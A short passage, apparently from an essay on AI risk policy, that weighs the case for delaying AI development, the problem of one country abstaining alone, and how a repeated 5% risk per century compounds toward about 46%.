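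The case for waiting depends on whether the extra time would make AI safer and whether every country waited. A country that gave up AI alone would lose the benefits and still face the danger from anyone who went ahead. The 14% figure also holds only if developers take the gamble once. If they repeated the 5% gamble every century with new systems, the figure would rise to about 46%, and building now would be the worst choice on both timescales.
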